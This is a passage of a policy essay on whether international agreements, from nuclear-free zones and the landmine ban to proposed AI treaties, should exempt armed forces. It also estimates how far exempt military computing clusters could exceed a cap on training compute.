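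A defender of the zones can reply that a successful ban leaves few traces. A planner who knows that a government has promised not to store nuclear weapons in Puerto Rico will not propose storing them there, so no archive will contain a rejected proposal. The British records give this argument some support. Soon after the invasion, officials prepared a six-page Ministry of Defence minute, *Falklands*. According to its catalogue entry, it covers Tlatelolco, Argentina's failure to ratify that treaty, the Antarctic Treaty and Britain's no-use assurance. If officials check their treaty obligations at the start of a war, they presumably also do so in peacetime.

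A sceptic would reply that the nuclear powers have behaved in much the same way where no ban applies. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, inside or outside a zone. The five powers also keep no known nuclear weapons on land in most of the countries that have never joined a zone, because most countries are of no use to them as nuclear bases. On this view, the ban in Paraguay rules out a deployment that no nuclear power would have made anyway.

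Both arguments are reasonable, but the defender's is harder to test and could be used to excuse any treaty that had no visible results. The evidence suggests that zones can influence how a nuclear power handles its weapons near the edge of what a protocol forbids, but it does not show that zones have prevented a deployment that a nuclear power badly wanted.

### What statistics can add

No published statistical study appears to isolate the effect of the zones on the nuclear powers, and one would be difficult to design. Five nuclear-weapon states and five zones give only 25 pairs to compare. The most important outcome, the use of nuclear weapons, has not occurred in any of them, so it does not vary between pairs. Deployments do vary, but governments keep them secret.

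Researchers have done much more work on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has around 190 members. They ask whether joining makes a non-nuclear state less likely to seek nuclear weapons. This is hard to answer because the states most willing to join may be those least interested in the weapons.

An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose that 80 of 100 states have no interest in nuclear weapons and the other 20 are tempted. Half of the tempted states will try to build the weapons whether or not they join a treaty, so the treaty has no effect. Suppose also that 76 of the uninterested states join, but only four of the tempted ones.

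| | Uninterested states | Tempted states | States that seek the weapon | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 76 | 4 | 2 of 80 | 2.5% |
| Non-members | 4 | 16 | 8 of 20 | 40% |

Non-members are 16 times as likely as members to seek the weapon, even though the treaty had no effect. If researchers could compare only the tempted states, they would find the same rate, one half, in both groups. But they cannot observe temptation directly, so they have to estimate it from measurable factors such as a state's rivalries, alliances and past military disputes.

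Thirteen quantitative studies of the NPT's effect on nuclear proliferation, summarised in a table by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, reached conflicting conclusions. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites the table and considers whether the question is "fundamentally unidentified", meaning that no analysis of the available data could separate the treaty's effect from other causes.

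In a 2016 study, Fuhrmann and Lupu used a method meant to account for the fact that states choose whether to join the treaty, and they still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. A second CSIS article, *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, draws two explanations from their work. The treaty reduces each state's uncertainty about what the others are doing, which gives states more to lose by cheating, and domestic politics helps keep governments in compliance.

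Their study is the best quantitative evidence that a nuclear treaty has changed behaviour, but its finding depends on how well the method measures a government's private interest in the bomb. There are also few non-members to compare with, because almost every state has joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and all three have nuclear weapons, but they had unusually strong reasons to want them.

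The finding also concerns states that gave up, under inspection, a weapon they did not have. A treaty could work well for them but poorly for nuclear powers, because the zone protocols limit weapons those powers already have and do not provide for inspectors.

### Landmines

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. Britain and France joined it, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Because these three states stayed out, the convention is a good test of the sceptic's assumption that states do not respond to rules they have not accepted.

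The United States took part in the final negotiations and asked for exemptions for the defence of South Korea and for anti-personnel mines that it packaged with anti-tank mines. The other governments refused, and the United States did not join the treaty. This much fits the sceptic's second premise well.

American conduct then moved towards the ban anyway. In 1998 President Bill Clinton set a goal of joining by 2006 if the armed forces could find suitable alternatives. President George W. Bush dropped that goal in 2004 but decided to give up mines that stay active indefinitely. In 2014 President Barack Obama ruled out using anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula. Between the 1991 Gulf War and 2022, the only reported American use was a single incident in Afghanistan in 2002.

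The convention only partly explains American restraint. Congress had suspended exports of these mines in 1992, five years before the convention. American forces also spent most of this period fighting insurgents, and minefields would have endangered their own patrols and nearby civilians. The international campaign that produced the convention may also have produced the American restraint, whether or not it led to a treaty. But without the convention, it is hard to explain Clinton's goal of joining it or Obama's policy, which closely followed its terms outside Korea.

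The restraint was also easy to undo. President Donald Trump lifted Obama's limits in 2020, and President Joe Biden restored them in 2022. But in November 2024 Biden agreed to supply anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which had promised never to acquire them when it joined the convention. Russia has shown far less restraint, laying mines across large parts of Ukraine since it invaded in 2022.

Russia's conduct has in turn led five members that border it to leave the convention. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. They argued that they could not safely renounce a weapon that Russia would use against them. Under the convention, a state at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the war ends. Ukraine instead announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention, although the convention has no procedure for this.

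These departures are a defeat, as campaigners have said, but they are also evidence that the convention had restrained the states that left, because a state with no use for mines would not have bothered to withdraw. Finland stayed out until 2012 because its army relied on mines, and it destroyed about a million of them after joining.

The departures also show that a great power's absence can weaken a ban among the states that joined it. The nuclear-weapon-free zones have not faced this problem, partly because most of their members could not build a nuclear weapon quickly. When a ban covers something cheap and easy to make, such as landmines, members can leave within months to match a hostile neighbour outside it.

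## Military exclusions in the AI agreements that exist

The United States stayed out of the landmine ban after other governments refused the exemptions it asked for. Governments writing rules on AI have mostly avoided that dispute by leaving armed forces out of their general agreements. They discuss military AI separately but have not yet agreed on binding rules for it.

### Three ways to leave out an army

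In September 2024 the Council of Europe opened for signature the first legally binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. Parties to the convention promise to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States outside Europe may join. The convention takes effect once five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it.

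Article 3 excludes matters relating to national defence from the convention altogether. It also allows a party not to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that those activities comply with international law and respect the party's democratic institutions. This condition adds little to an intelligence service's duties, since human-rights treaties already bind its government.

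The Council of Europe's 1949 statute already kept national defence out of its work, so excluding defence from the treaty conceded little. The statute does not mention national security, so the negotiators had to settle that exclusion themselves. The United States, Britain and Israel signed on the first day, but China and Russia did not. The American and Israeli governments now oppose binding rules even on autonomous weapons, and neither seems likely to sign an AI treaty that covered its armed forces. The exclusions probably helped persuade them to sign this one, but until a state ratifies the treaty, its signature only obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

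The European Union's AI Act (2024) is a regulation, which applies directly as law in the member states. France is the only great power it binds, though American and Chinese companies must follow it when they sell in the EU. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The Act's preamble justifies this on the grounds that the EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, and that public international law is a more suitable framework for military AI. The second argument would be stronger if states had agreed on any specific rules for military AI, beyond the general laws of war.

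In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel to report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance that brings together governments, companies and others. Both mandates are limited to non-military uses (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). Neither body can bind anyone, so the exclusion only limits what they study and discuss. Bruun and her colleagues trace the panel to a worry that powerful states and companies too easily steer discussion of AI. The exclusion still matters because that worry applies even more to military AI, where governments also keep much of the evidence secret.

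### One model, three customers

Suppose a French company trains a general-purpose model and sells it to a bank, a police force and the French army. The bank uses it to judge loan applicants, the police use it to assess evidence, and the army uses it to rank possible targets, which officers then approve or reject. Assume that the Council of Europe convention binds France and that all the duties in the AI Act have taken effect.

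| | Council of Europe convention | EU AI Act | UN panel and dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's loan decisions | Covered, though France may choose the means | Covered as a high-risk use | Within the mandate |
| Police evidence | Covered, unless it concerns national security | Covered as a high-risk use | Within the mandate |
| Army's target list | Not covered | Not covered | Outside the mandate |
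| The model itself | Mostly only after release | Covered | Within the mandate, apart from military uses |

The AI Act distinguishes a model from the systems built on it, and Article 2(3) excludes only systems. Because the company sells its model to a bank, it must meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models, such as documenting how it trained the model. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes the model poses a "systemic risk", and the company must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The French army would therefore buy a model whose maker had to test it, although the Act does not govern how the army uses it.

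The AI Act exempts AI systems only if they are used exclusively for military purposes. It still covers a system that a company sells for both military and civilian purposes. It also covers a military system that someone later uses for a civilian purpose, as when an army lends its image-analysis software to firefighters searching for flood victims. The Act is therefore a counterexample to the sceptic's argument that exempting military work would exempt any developer with a defence customer.

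The company could avoid the Act by training a model only for the army. A lawyer could argue that the Act's duties for models still apply, since the exclusion mentions only systems, but France would presumably answer that national security is its own responsibility. The army could also take a copy of the civilian model and train it further on military data, which would be cheaper. The Act would cover the original but not the army's version. An exclusion drafted this way therefore works well if most of the danger comes from the expensive original training, and less well if it comes from what users add later.

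The Council of Europe convention affects the model much less. It covers an AI system's whole life cycle, but it mostly exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use. The convention would therefore not cover most of the training, even if the company had no military customer.

### Principles for armed forces

Only a forum that deals with military AI could address the army's target list. The broadest one outside the UN is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. The summits cover military uses of AI from logistics to targeting.

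At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed a list of 20 non-binding principles, according to Dawn. The principles affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourage clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training. They also encourage states to share information on how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security".

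The United States and China did not endorse the principles. The United States was one of about 60 states that endorsed a more modest "blueprint for action" at the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024. China had joined a brief call to action at the first summit but did not endorse the Seoul blueprint.

Support may have fallen because the commitments became more concrete. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told reporters that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. That would fit Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument that agreements with many members tend to require little of them. But several delegates blamed tensions between the United States and its European allies, which made some governments hesitant to sign anything jointly. With only three summits to compare, it is hard to separate the two explanations.

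The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the governments' problem as a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each wants responsible limits but fears restricting itself while its adversaries do not. The comparison fits a limit on how fast or how independently a weapon may act, but it fits the A Coruña principles less well, because an army gains from testing its weapons and training their operators even if its enemy does neither.

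The UN General Assembly has also taken up military AI apart from autonomous weapons. Its December 2025 resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, with the United States, Russia and Israel among those opposed. China neither opposed it nor abstained. The resolution scheduled three days of informal exchanges in Geneva for June 2026. Governments seem to have less to say about this subject than about autonomous weapons. When the UN Secretary-General asked for their views on autonomous weapons in 2024, 73 states replied, but only 31 replied when he asked about other military AI, as Bruun and colleagues note.

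### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Talks on autonomous weapons are much further along. They take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties, including all five great powers. A group of government experts has met since 2017 to discuss weapons that, once activated, find and attack targets without further human intervention.

The experts spent much of 2025 on two words that determine the scope of any future rule. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep one of them, "lethal", in the name and description of the weapons. Most states wanted to delete it, because keeping it would let a government claim that a weapon built to destroy radars or merely injure people was not covered. The International Committee of the Red Cross suggested getting around this problem by adding a sentence explaining that a weapon still fits the description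 even if a particular use kills nobody. Israel and the United States initially supported this.

The other disputed word was "identify". India, Japan and Singapore wanted the description to cover only weapons that identify possible targets, select one and attack it. Britain, New Zealand and others thought "select" was enough. Suppose an officer marks ten enemy tanks on a map and sends a drone to destroy whichever three it can reach. The drone selects and attacks, but the officer did the identifying, so the longer description arguably excludes the drone. Supporters of the longer description worried that without "identify" the rule would cover ordinary guided missiles. The group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), provisionally kept both "lethal" and "identify".

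Neither version covers the French army's target list, because officers approve each target before anyone attacks it. An AI system that recommends a thousand targets a day to a tired officer is not an autonomous weapon, though it may cause more harm than an autonomous drone. The EU has left such systems to international law, and the most advanced international talks on military AI don't cover them either.

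Support has grown for a two-tier instrument that would ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use in compliance with the laws of war, and restrict the rest. The ban would add little by itself, since the law already forbids armies to use such weapons, though it could settle which weapons fall into that category. The restrictions matter more. Most states accept the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" as a description of what armies must ensure. But the United States regards control and judgment as useful guidance, while Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross consider them requirements that the law already implies.

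According to a United Nations transcript, the experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026 without deciding whether the instrument should be binding. Türkiye accepted the report but told the meeting that the group's work should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument.

### Positions at the November conference

The parties met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 for a review conference, held every five years, to decide whether to start negotiating. The chair proposed two years of negotiations on a binding protocol.

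The United States wanted five more years of expert talks leading to a non-binding document. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) quotes the US paper explaining why. The United States argued that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, that nobody has shown such weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy can even reduce the danger to civilians. It also argued that governments can adopt and update non-binding rules faster than a treaty, and that a treaty would create separate legal regimes for the states that ratified it.

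The argument about speed has some merit for a technology that changes every few months. But governments can also drop non-binding rules quickly, as successive American presidents did with their policies on landmines. The objection to separate legal regimes applies to every treaty, including those the United States has joined. The American position has also hardened. The United States voted for the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 and against the next one in 2025, after a change of administration.

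Russia had resisted binding rules before but did not publicly state a position ahead of the conference, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). Israel opposed a binding agreement and, like the United States and Russia, argued that existing law was enough.

China's position is the hardest to state. In October 2026, the General Assembly voted 163 to five for negotiations on autonomous weapons, and China was one of nine states that abstained. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, calls this "carefully cultivated ambiguity" in The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) counted China among 40 countries that wanted new law, but "on use only". A ban on use alone would let China develop, build and stockpile the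 weapons. In a 2018 paper for the expert talks, China also described the weapons in question as impossible to stop once started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would resemble the bans on orbital bombs and seabed missiles, which required the great powers to give up little.

Britain and France did not oppose negotiations, and together with Germany they proposed an instrument whose legal status would remain open. Khaama Press reports that seven states, led by Brazil, wanted to negotiate binding rules, and that about 100 countries supported such rules within a fairly short time. In August the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the experts' text, 66 of them parties to the weapons convention.

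### How one objection stops a majority

The convention's parties decide by consensus, which in practice means that any party can block a proposal by formally objecting. The United States, Russia and Israel were among the five states that voted against the General Assembly resolution, which passed with 163 votes in favour. Under the convention's consensus rule, any one of the three could have blocked it.

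A party can object at every stage, not only to the final text. On the first day, Russia refused to adopt the agenda unless observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, spoke only at the end of the session. No other state backed the demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, but the meeting could not continue without an agenda, and the chair sent the delegates into private talks.

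The supporters of a treaty spent the rest of the week giving up parts of the proposal, hoping that Russia and the United States would accept what remained. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the changes draft by draft. By Thursday evening delegates had bracketed every operative part as disputed. On Friday the chair's protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. After midnight it became an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then one containing binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three the parties had dropped both phrases and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an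 instrument".

Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and his account of the closed meetings depends partly on what delegates told him. News agency reports confirm the outcome, including the word "elaborate", but not each step.

The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", A News reported. The mandate is slightly stronger than its predecessors. The 2021 conference asked the experts to consider and elaborate "possible measures", and from 2024 they were to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". Now they are to produce the instrument. But the parties must still adopt it by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block it again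 in 2028.

China does not appear in Løvold's account of the last night, but its absence is not evidence that it would have accepted a treaty. When other states object openly, a government with similar doubts can keep quiet and avoid the blame.

A great power may block a treaty it could simply decline to join because a treaty can put pressure even on states that stay out. The landmine ban seems to have influenced American policy although the United States never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same, and could also make allies reluctant to fight alongside forces that used such weapons. Blocking the negotiations delays both this pressure and the treaty's legal obligations.

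The veto applies only inside the convention. Supporters could negotiate through the General Assembly, which decides by vote, or on their own, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. In March 2026 the chair of the expert group, Robert in den Bosch, warned that failed talks could lead to a treaty outside the convention, Le Poidevin reported. Such a treaty would probably have stronger rules but no American, Russian or Israeli signature. Its value would depend on how much those states responded to a rule they had rejected. The American and Russian records on landmines give some reason to hope for a response from the United States but almost none from Russia.

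The convention's parties have banned a weapon by consensus before. In 1995 they adopted a protocol against blinding lasers, which all five great powers later joined. The United States and China had both worked on such lasers, so the weapons had some value to them. The protocol bans only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies may still use lasers to measure distance or disable cameras, even if a beam accidentally blinds someone. That limit was easier to define than one on autonomous weapons, because armies could give up deliberate blinding and keep the lasers they used every day. The software that a treaty on autonomous weapons would restrict may be the part armies want most.

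The Geneva talks also offer little of the verification that helped persuade great powers to limit their forces in the past. The INF treaty and New START let each side check that the other was complying. The experts' draft covers the description of the weapons, the laws of war, prohibitions, compliance measures and accountability, but it does not provide for states to inspect each other. Inspections would be difficult anyway, because a drone that needs an operator's approval can look identical to one that does not, and a software update can turn one into the other. The lack of verification does not fully explain the American objection, however, because the United States objects to binding rules as such.

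### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed at a meeting in Peru that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, and neither side offered a way to verify it. There is no public evidence that either government wanted a machine to make that decision, so they probably gave up little by affirming this. The statement is also narrow. It would still allow a president to order a counterattack because an AI system had falsely detected incoming missiles, since a human would have made the decision.

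In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular AI dialogue, with the next exchange due in November. The Chinese foreign ministry described the dialogue as a way to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", according to the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The American description was similar, and neither limited the talks to civilian AI, although the UN had limited its panel in that way. Ahead of the November meeting, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

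Military use did come up when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries his account. (Bessent's own term was "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. If anyone read it literally, the agreement would cover no drone now in service.)

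The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua, the state news agency, quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". The passage quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) does not mention military decisions. Trump and Xi's joint declaration with President Putin does not mention AI. As Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored.

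The two halves of Bessent's sentence also lead to different rules. Suppose an American general orders an attack on an enemy's air defences and releases 500 drones, which spend two days choosing and destroying targets without further instructions. If humans must take part in any military decision, each drone's choice of target arguably needs a human, but if the rule is only that AI may not start a major action by itself, the general's order satisfies it. Bessent later put it the second way, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". On that reading, the agreement permits almost every weapon under discussion in Geneva, where the United States was resisting binding rules that same week.

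The Shenzhen understanding creates no evident legal duty and allows no verification. It may still influence conduct, because an American or Chinese officer who opposes handing a decision to a machine can now cite their president. But both governments would probably have kept humans in charge of launching major operations without it, so evidence of an effect would have to come from smaller decisions.

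Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told the news agency AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The incident channel is a more modest aim, but it also needs a defined scope. Stephen Wu, an investment-fund founder, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would answer at each end.

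A military exclusion would do particular damage to a channel for reporting AI incidents between the United States and China. Suppose AI agents break into the control system of a Chinese power grid, and Chinese officials trace them to computers in the United States. The officials need to know whether this is an attack by the American armed forces or an accident at a private laboratory. If the channel covered only civilian incidents, they would have to know the answer before they could use the channel to ask. The two governments could let either side report any incident without requiring the other to reveal what its armed forces were doing. The United States could then at least deny an attack, though China would still have to decide whether to believe the denial.

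## Drafting an agreement on frontier AI training

No international agreement yet limits how much computing power a government or company may use to train an AI model. The EU's AI Act adds duties for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP but does not prohibit training them. Researchers have proposed agreements that would go further, but they disagree about whether these should cover armed forces.

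### A cap that covers armed forces

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, drafted a full treaty with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They fear that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, could cause human extinction if developers built it before learning to control it. Their treaty would hold AI capabilities roughly where they are until developers know how to control superintelligence, possibly for decades.

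The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are unrestricted. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models, because many of these are publicly available and nobody can withdraw them. Some developers already train above the ban's threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

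The cap is this low partly because training methods improve. According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. After two more years at that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. The draft therefore also bans research that would make training much more efficient.

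To enforce the cap, the draft controls chips, measuring their computing power in units of the H100, an AI chip designed by the American company Nvidia. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) must be at a declared site that other parties can monitor. Three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building would exceed this limit.

The draft does not exempt armed forces. Each government would promise not to conduct a banned training run and to stop everyone else in its jurisdiction from doing so. The draft counts every supercomputer as a covered group of chips, which would include the machines that simulate nuclear explosions. A government would have to register the location, type and number of these chips, update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any, though it could report an emergency transfer afterwards.

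Armed forces could still run existing models and train small ones without asking anybody. But for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the government must disclose all the training code and data, and inspectors from both the United States and China must be on site and approve the run in writing. If the US Air Force wanted to train a targeting model with 10^23 FLOP, it would need a Chinese inspector's written approval. To protect classified data, the draft requires that inspectors' access be supervised and logged, and forbids them to take away data or storage devices. Even with these protections, an air force seems unlikely to agree.

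The draft is more flexible about monitoring chips. At sites sensitive for national security, it allows more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues expect armed forces and intelligence agencies to want no monitoring, but insist that somebody must still verify that their data centres are not used for banned work. The arrangement resembles managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention more than the American exclusion from nuclear inspections, because it changes how inspectors check a site but not what is allowed there.

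The United States and China would also have vetoes that other members lacked, because they would be the first members of the Executive Council, which runs the agreement by consensus. A challenge inspection needs the council's approval, so either government could block an inspection of its own base. Each could also veto decisions of the agreement's technical body, including, it seems, an order to switch off chips that inspectors cannot properly check. These vetoes would give the two countries something close to a military exemption, although the text contains none.

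*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a different council, which would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. A majority could order an inspection, so China or the United States could be outvoted on an inspection of its own territory. This rule is better for catching violations, but it makes both governments less likely to sign.

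### Certifying civilian AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) limits its proposal to civilian systems. An International AI Organization would certify that a state's oversight of AI meets international standards, rather than certifying individual firms or projects. Other states could refuse to import goods whose supply chains involve AI from an uncertified state.

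The import ban suits a civilian agreement. A carmaker that depended on uncertified AI would lose foreign customers and press its government to qualify. An army that uses uncertified AI to rank targets does not need foreign customers, so the ban would put little pressure on it.

Civilian rules are also easier to assess because governments publish them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) surveyed countries below the top rank in AI and found exclusions for defence or national security across the sample, similar to the one in the EU's AI Act. The survey did not count defence rules because many are unpublished, and an international certifier, like any outsider, would be unable to tell a secret rule from a missing one.

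An agreement that excludes military AI can still achieve quite a lot if its purpose is to make civilian products safe. A hospital's diagnostic system, for example, does not become more dangerous because an army has an unregulated one. The exclusion is much more harmful if the purpose is to stop anyone from training a model above a certain level of ability, because an army's model would have the same abilities as a company's.

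### What an exempt cluster could do

If a treaty kept the cap of 10^24 FLOP but exempted military computing centres, the size of those centres would determine how much the exemption mattered. The time a training run takes is

time = F ÷ (n × r × u)

Here F is the total FLOP, n is the number of chips, r is the number of operations each chip can do per second and u is the share of that capacity the run uses. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second in a common format for AI training. The table uses that rate and a utilisation of 40 per cent. The power figures are based on 700 watts per chip and exclude cooling and other equipment.

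| Chips | Power for the chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11 kW | 18 days | 5 years | About 2,500 years |
| 100 | 70 kW | 3 days | 289 days | About 400 years |
| 1,000 | 700 kW | 7 hours | 29 days | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 42 minutes | 3 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 145 days |

An exempt cluster of 16 chips would hardly weaken the cap, but one with 10,000 chips could train two models a week that each exceed it. In under five months, a cluster of 100,000 chips could train a model with 500 times the permitted computation, or about 100 times what OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120B.

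These figures assume that every chip works on a single run without interruption, and that utilisation stays the same however large the cluster is. Real clusters break down, and their chips spend time waiting for data from one another, so the largest ones would probably be slower than the table suggests. Newer chips would be faster. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 chips would need two years instead of five, because they assume 50 per cent utilisation and a less precise number format that doubles the chip's speed. Even if the table were ten times too optimistic, 10,000 chips would still exceed the cap within a month.

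The exemption would also attract civilian training runs. A company that could not lawfully train a large model at its own data centre could train it at a military one under a defence contract. This displacement would resemble the Soviet Union's transfer of tanks east of the Urals, but a training run is much easier to move than a tank.

The table also shows a weakness in the original draft. Sixteen undeclared chips would need five years to reach the main cap, but only about six months to exceed the limit of 10^23 on further training of an existing model. Under the more generous assumptions of Scher and colleagues, exceeding that limit would take 73 days. An armed force could therefore break the rule with two servers it would not have to declare, although it would gain much less than from training a new frontier model.

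### Keeping military AI recognisable

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think that inspections of AI itself would reveal too much. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they propose instead that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to keep military systems distinguishable from civilian ones. Members could give military AI its own hardware, run it on isolated networks, or add safety features or markers that civilian models lack.

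Vaynman and Volpe argue that companies might join because governments would pay more for compliant systems, shut non-members out of valuable markets and help with the costs. The cartel would need those companies because they build most of the technology.

Military and civilian AI could become easier to tell apart, as missiles and space rockets did. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while they still launched satellites from above ground. This made the two easy to tell apart, although arms control was not the reason they did it. With AI, armed forces already have good reasons to keep secret systems on separate networks.

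A marker in software is less reliable than a silo, though. It can help show that a system is military, but a system without one isn't necessarily civilian, because a government that wanted to hide the targeting software in a delivery drone would leave the marker out. The other members would need some way to check unmarked systems, which would bring back many of the inspections that Vaynman and Volpe hope to avoid.

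The cartel also would not limit training. An army could train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as long as it kept weapons built on the model recognisable. That condition might make a later treaty on AI weapons easier to verify, but it would do nothing about the dangers that worry Scher and his colleagues.

### Does a cap have to tell them apart?

The sceptic's third premise, that nobody can separate military from civilian frontier AI, is mostly right for finished models. Vaynman and Volpe point out that civilian AI software can be adapted for war very quickly, perhaps in hours, because the change requires new data rather than a new factory.

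A training cap does not require anyone to separate military from civilian AI. Like the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, it applies whatever the purpose. Inspectors have to establish how many operations a training run used, whether the model is for a bank or an army. The difficulty of separating the two uses therefore does not rule out a cap that covers everyone.

If drafters exempt military training, it becomes hard to keep military and civilian models separate. Suppose the French army from the earlier example trains a model with 10^26 FLOP at an exempt site and gives a copy to its supplier. The company now has a model it could not lawfully have trained. The treaty could forbid moving exempt models off military networks, but the files are easy to copy. The company could also train a smaller model on the exempt model's answers and keep that run below the reporting threshold. Inspectors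 would have to work out where a civilian model's abilities had come from, which is much harder than counting chips.

The sceptic can still rely on the second premise, that great powers will refuse a cap without an exemption. Their record suggests that they might accept such a cap if a rival accepted the same limit and each could check the other. But even a neutral cap would affect them unequally. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A treaty that froze training but let everybody keep their existing models would preserve that lead, and China might object for the same reason it objects to a freeze on nuclear warheads. The gap in AI is much smaller than the gap in warheads, though, and China might prefer to freeze it if it expected to fall further behind.

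### Smaller exemptions

Drafters could exempt only some military training. The most natural exemption would cover existing models, which the draft by Scher and colleagues already lets everyone use. Armed forces could also adapt these models to secret work without permission if they used less than 10^22 FLOP. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a short piece of text). For a model with 100 billion parameters, 10^22 FLOP is enough to train on about 17 billion tokens. This should cover a great many intelligence reports, so an army that only wanted to adapt an existing model would have little need for a further exemption.

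This exemption becomes riskier the later states agree to it. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough that using them would greatly speed up the creation of superintelligence. They argue that if a model could do much of the work of AI research, states would have to control its use as well as its training.

A second possibility is to exempt specialised systems. The draft lets its technical body approve larger runs for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the body considers safe. The text neither lists nor excludes military systems, so software that finds mines in sonar recordings might qualify. The United States or China could veto any exemption, so neither could get one that the other considered dangerous. (*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* requires a two-thirds vote of its larger council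 instead.) The main difficulty is that somebody has to inspect the training code and data to confirm that a mine-finding system does nothing else.

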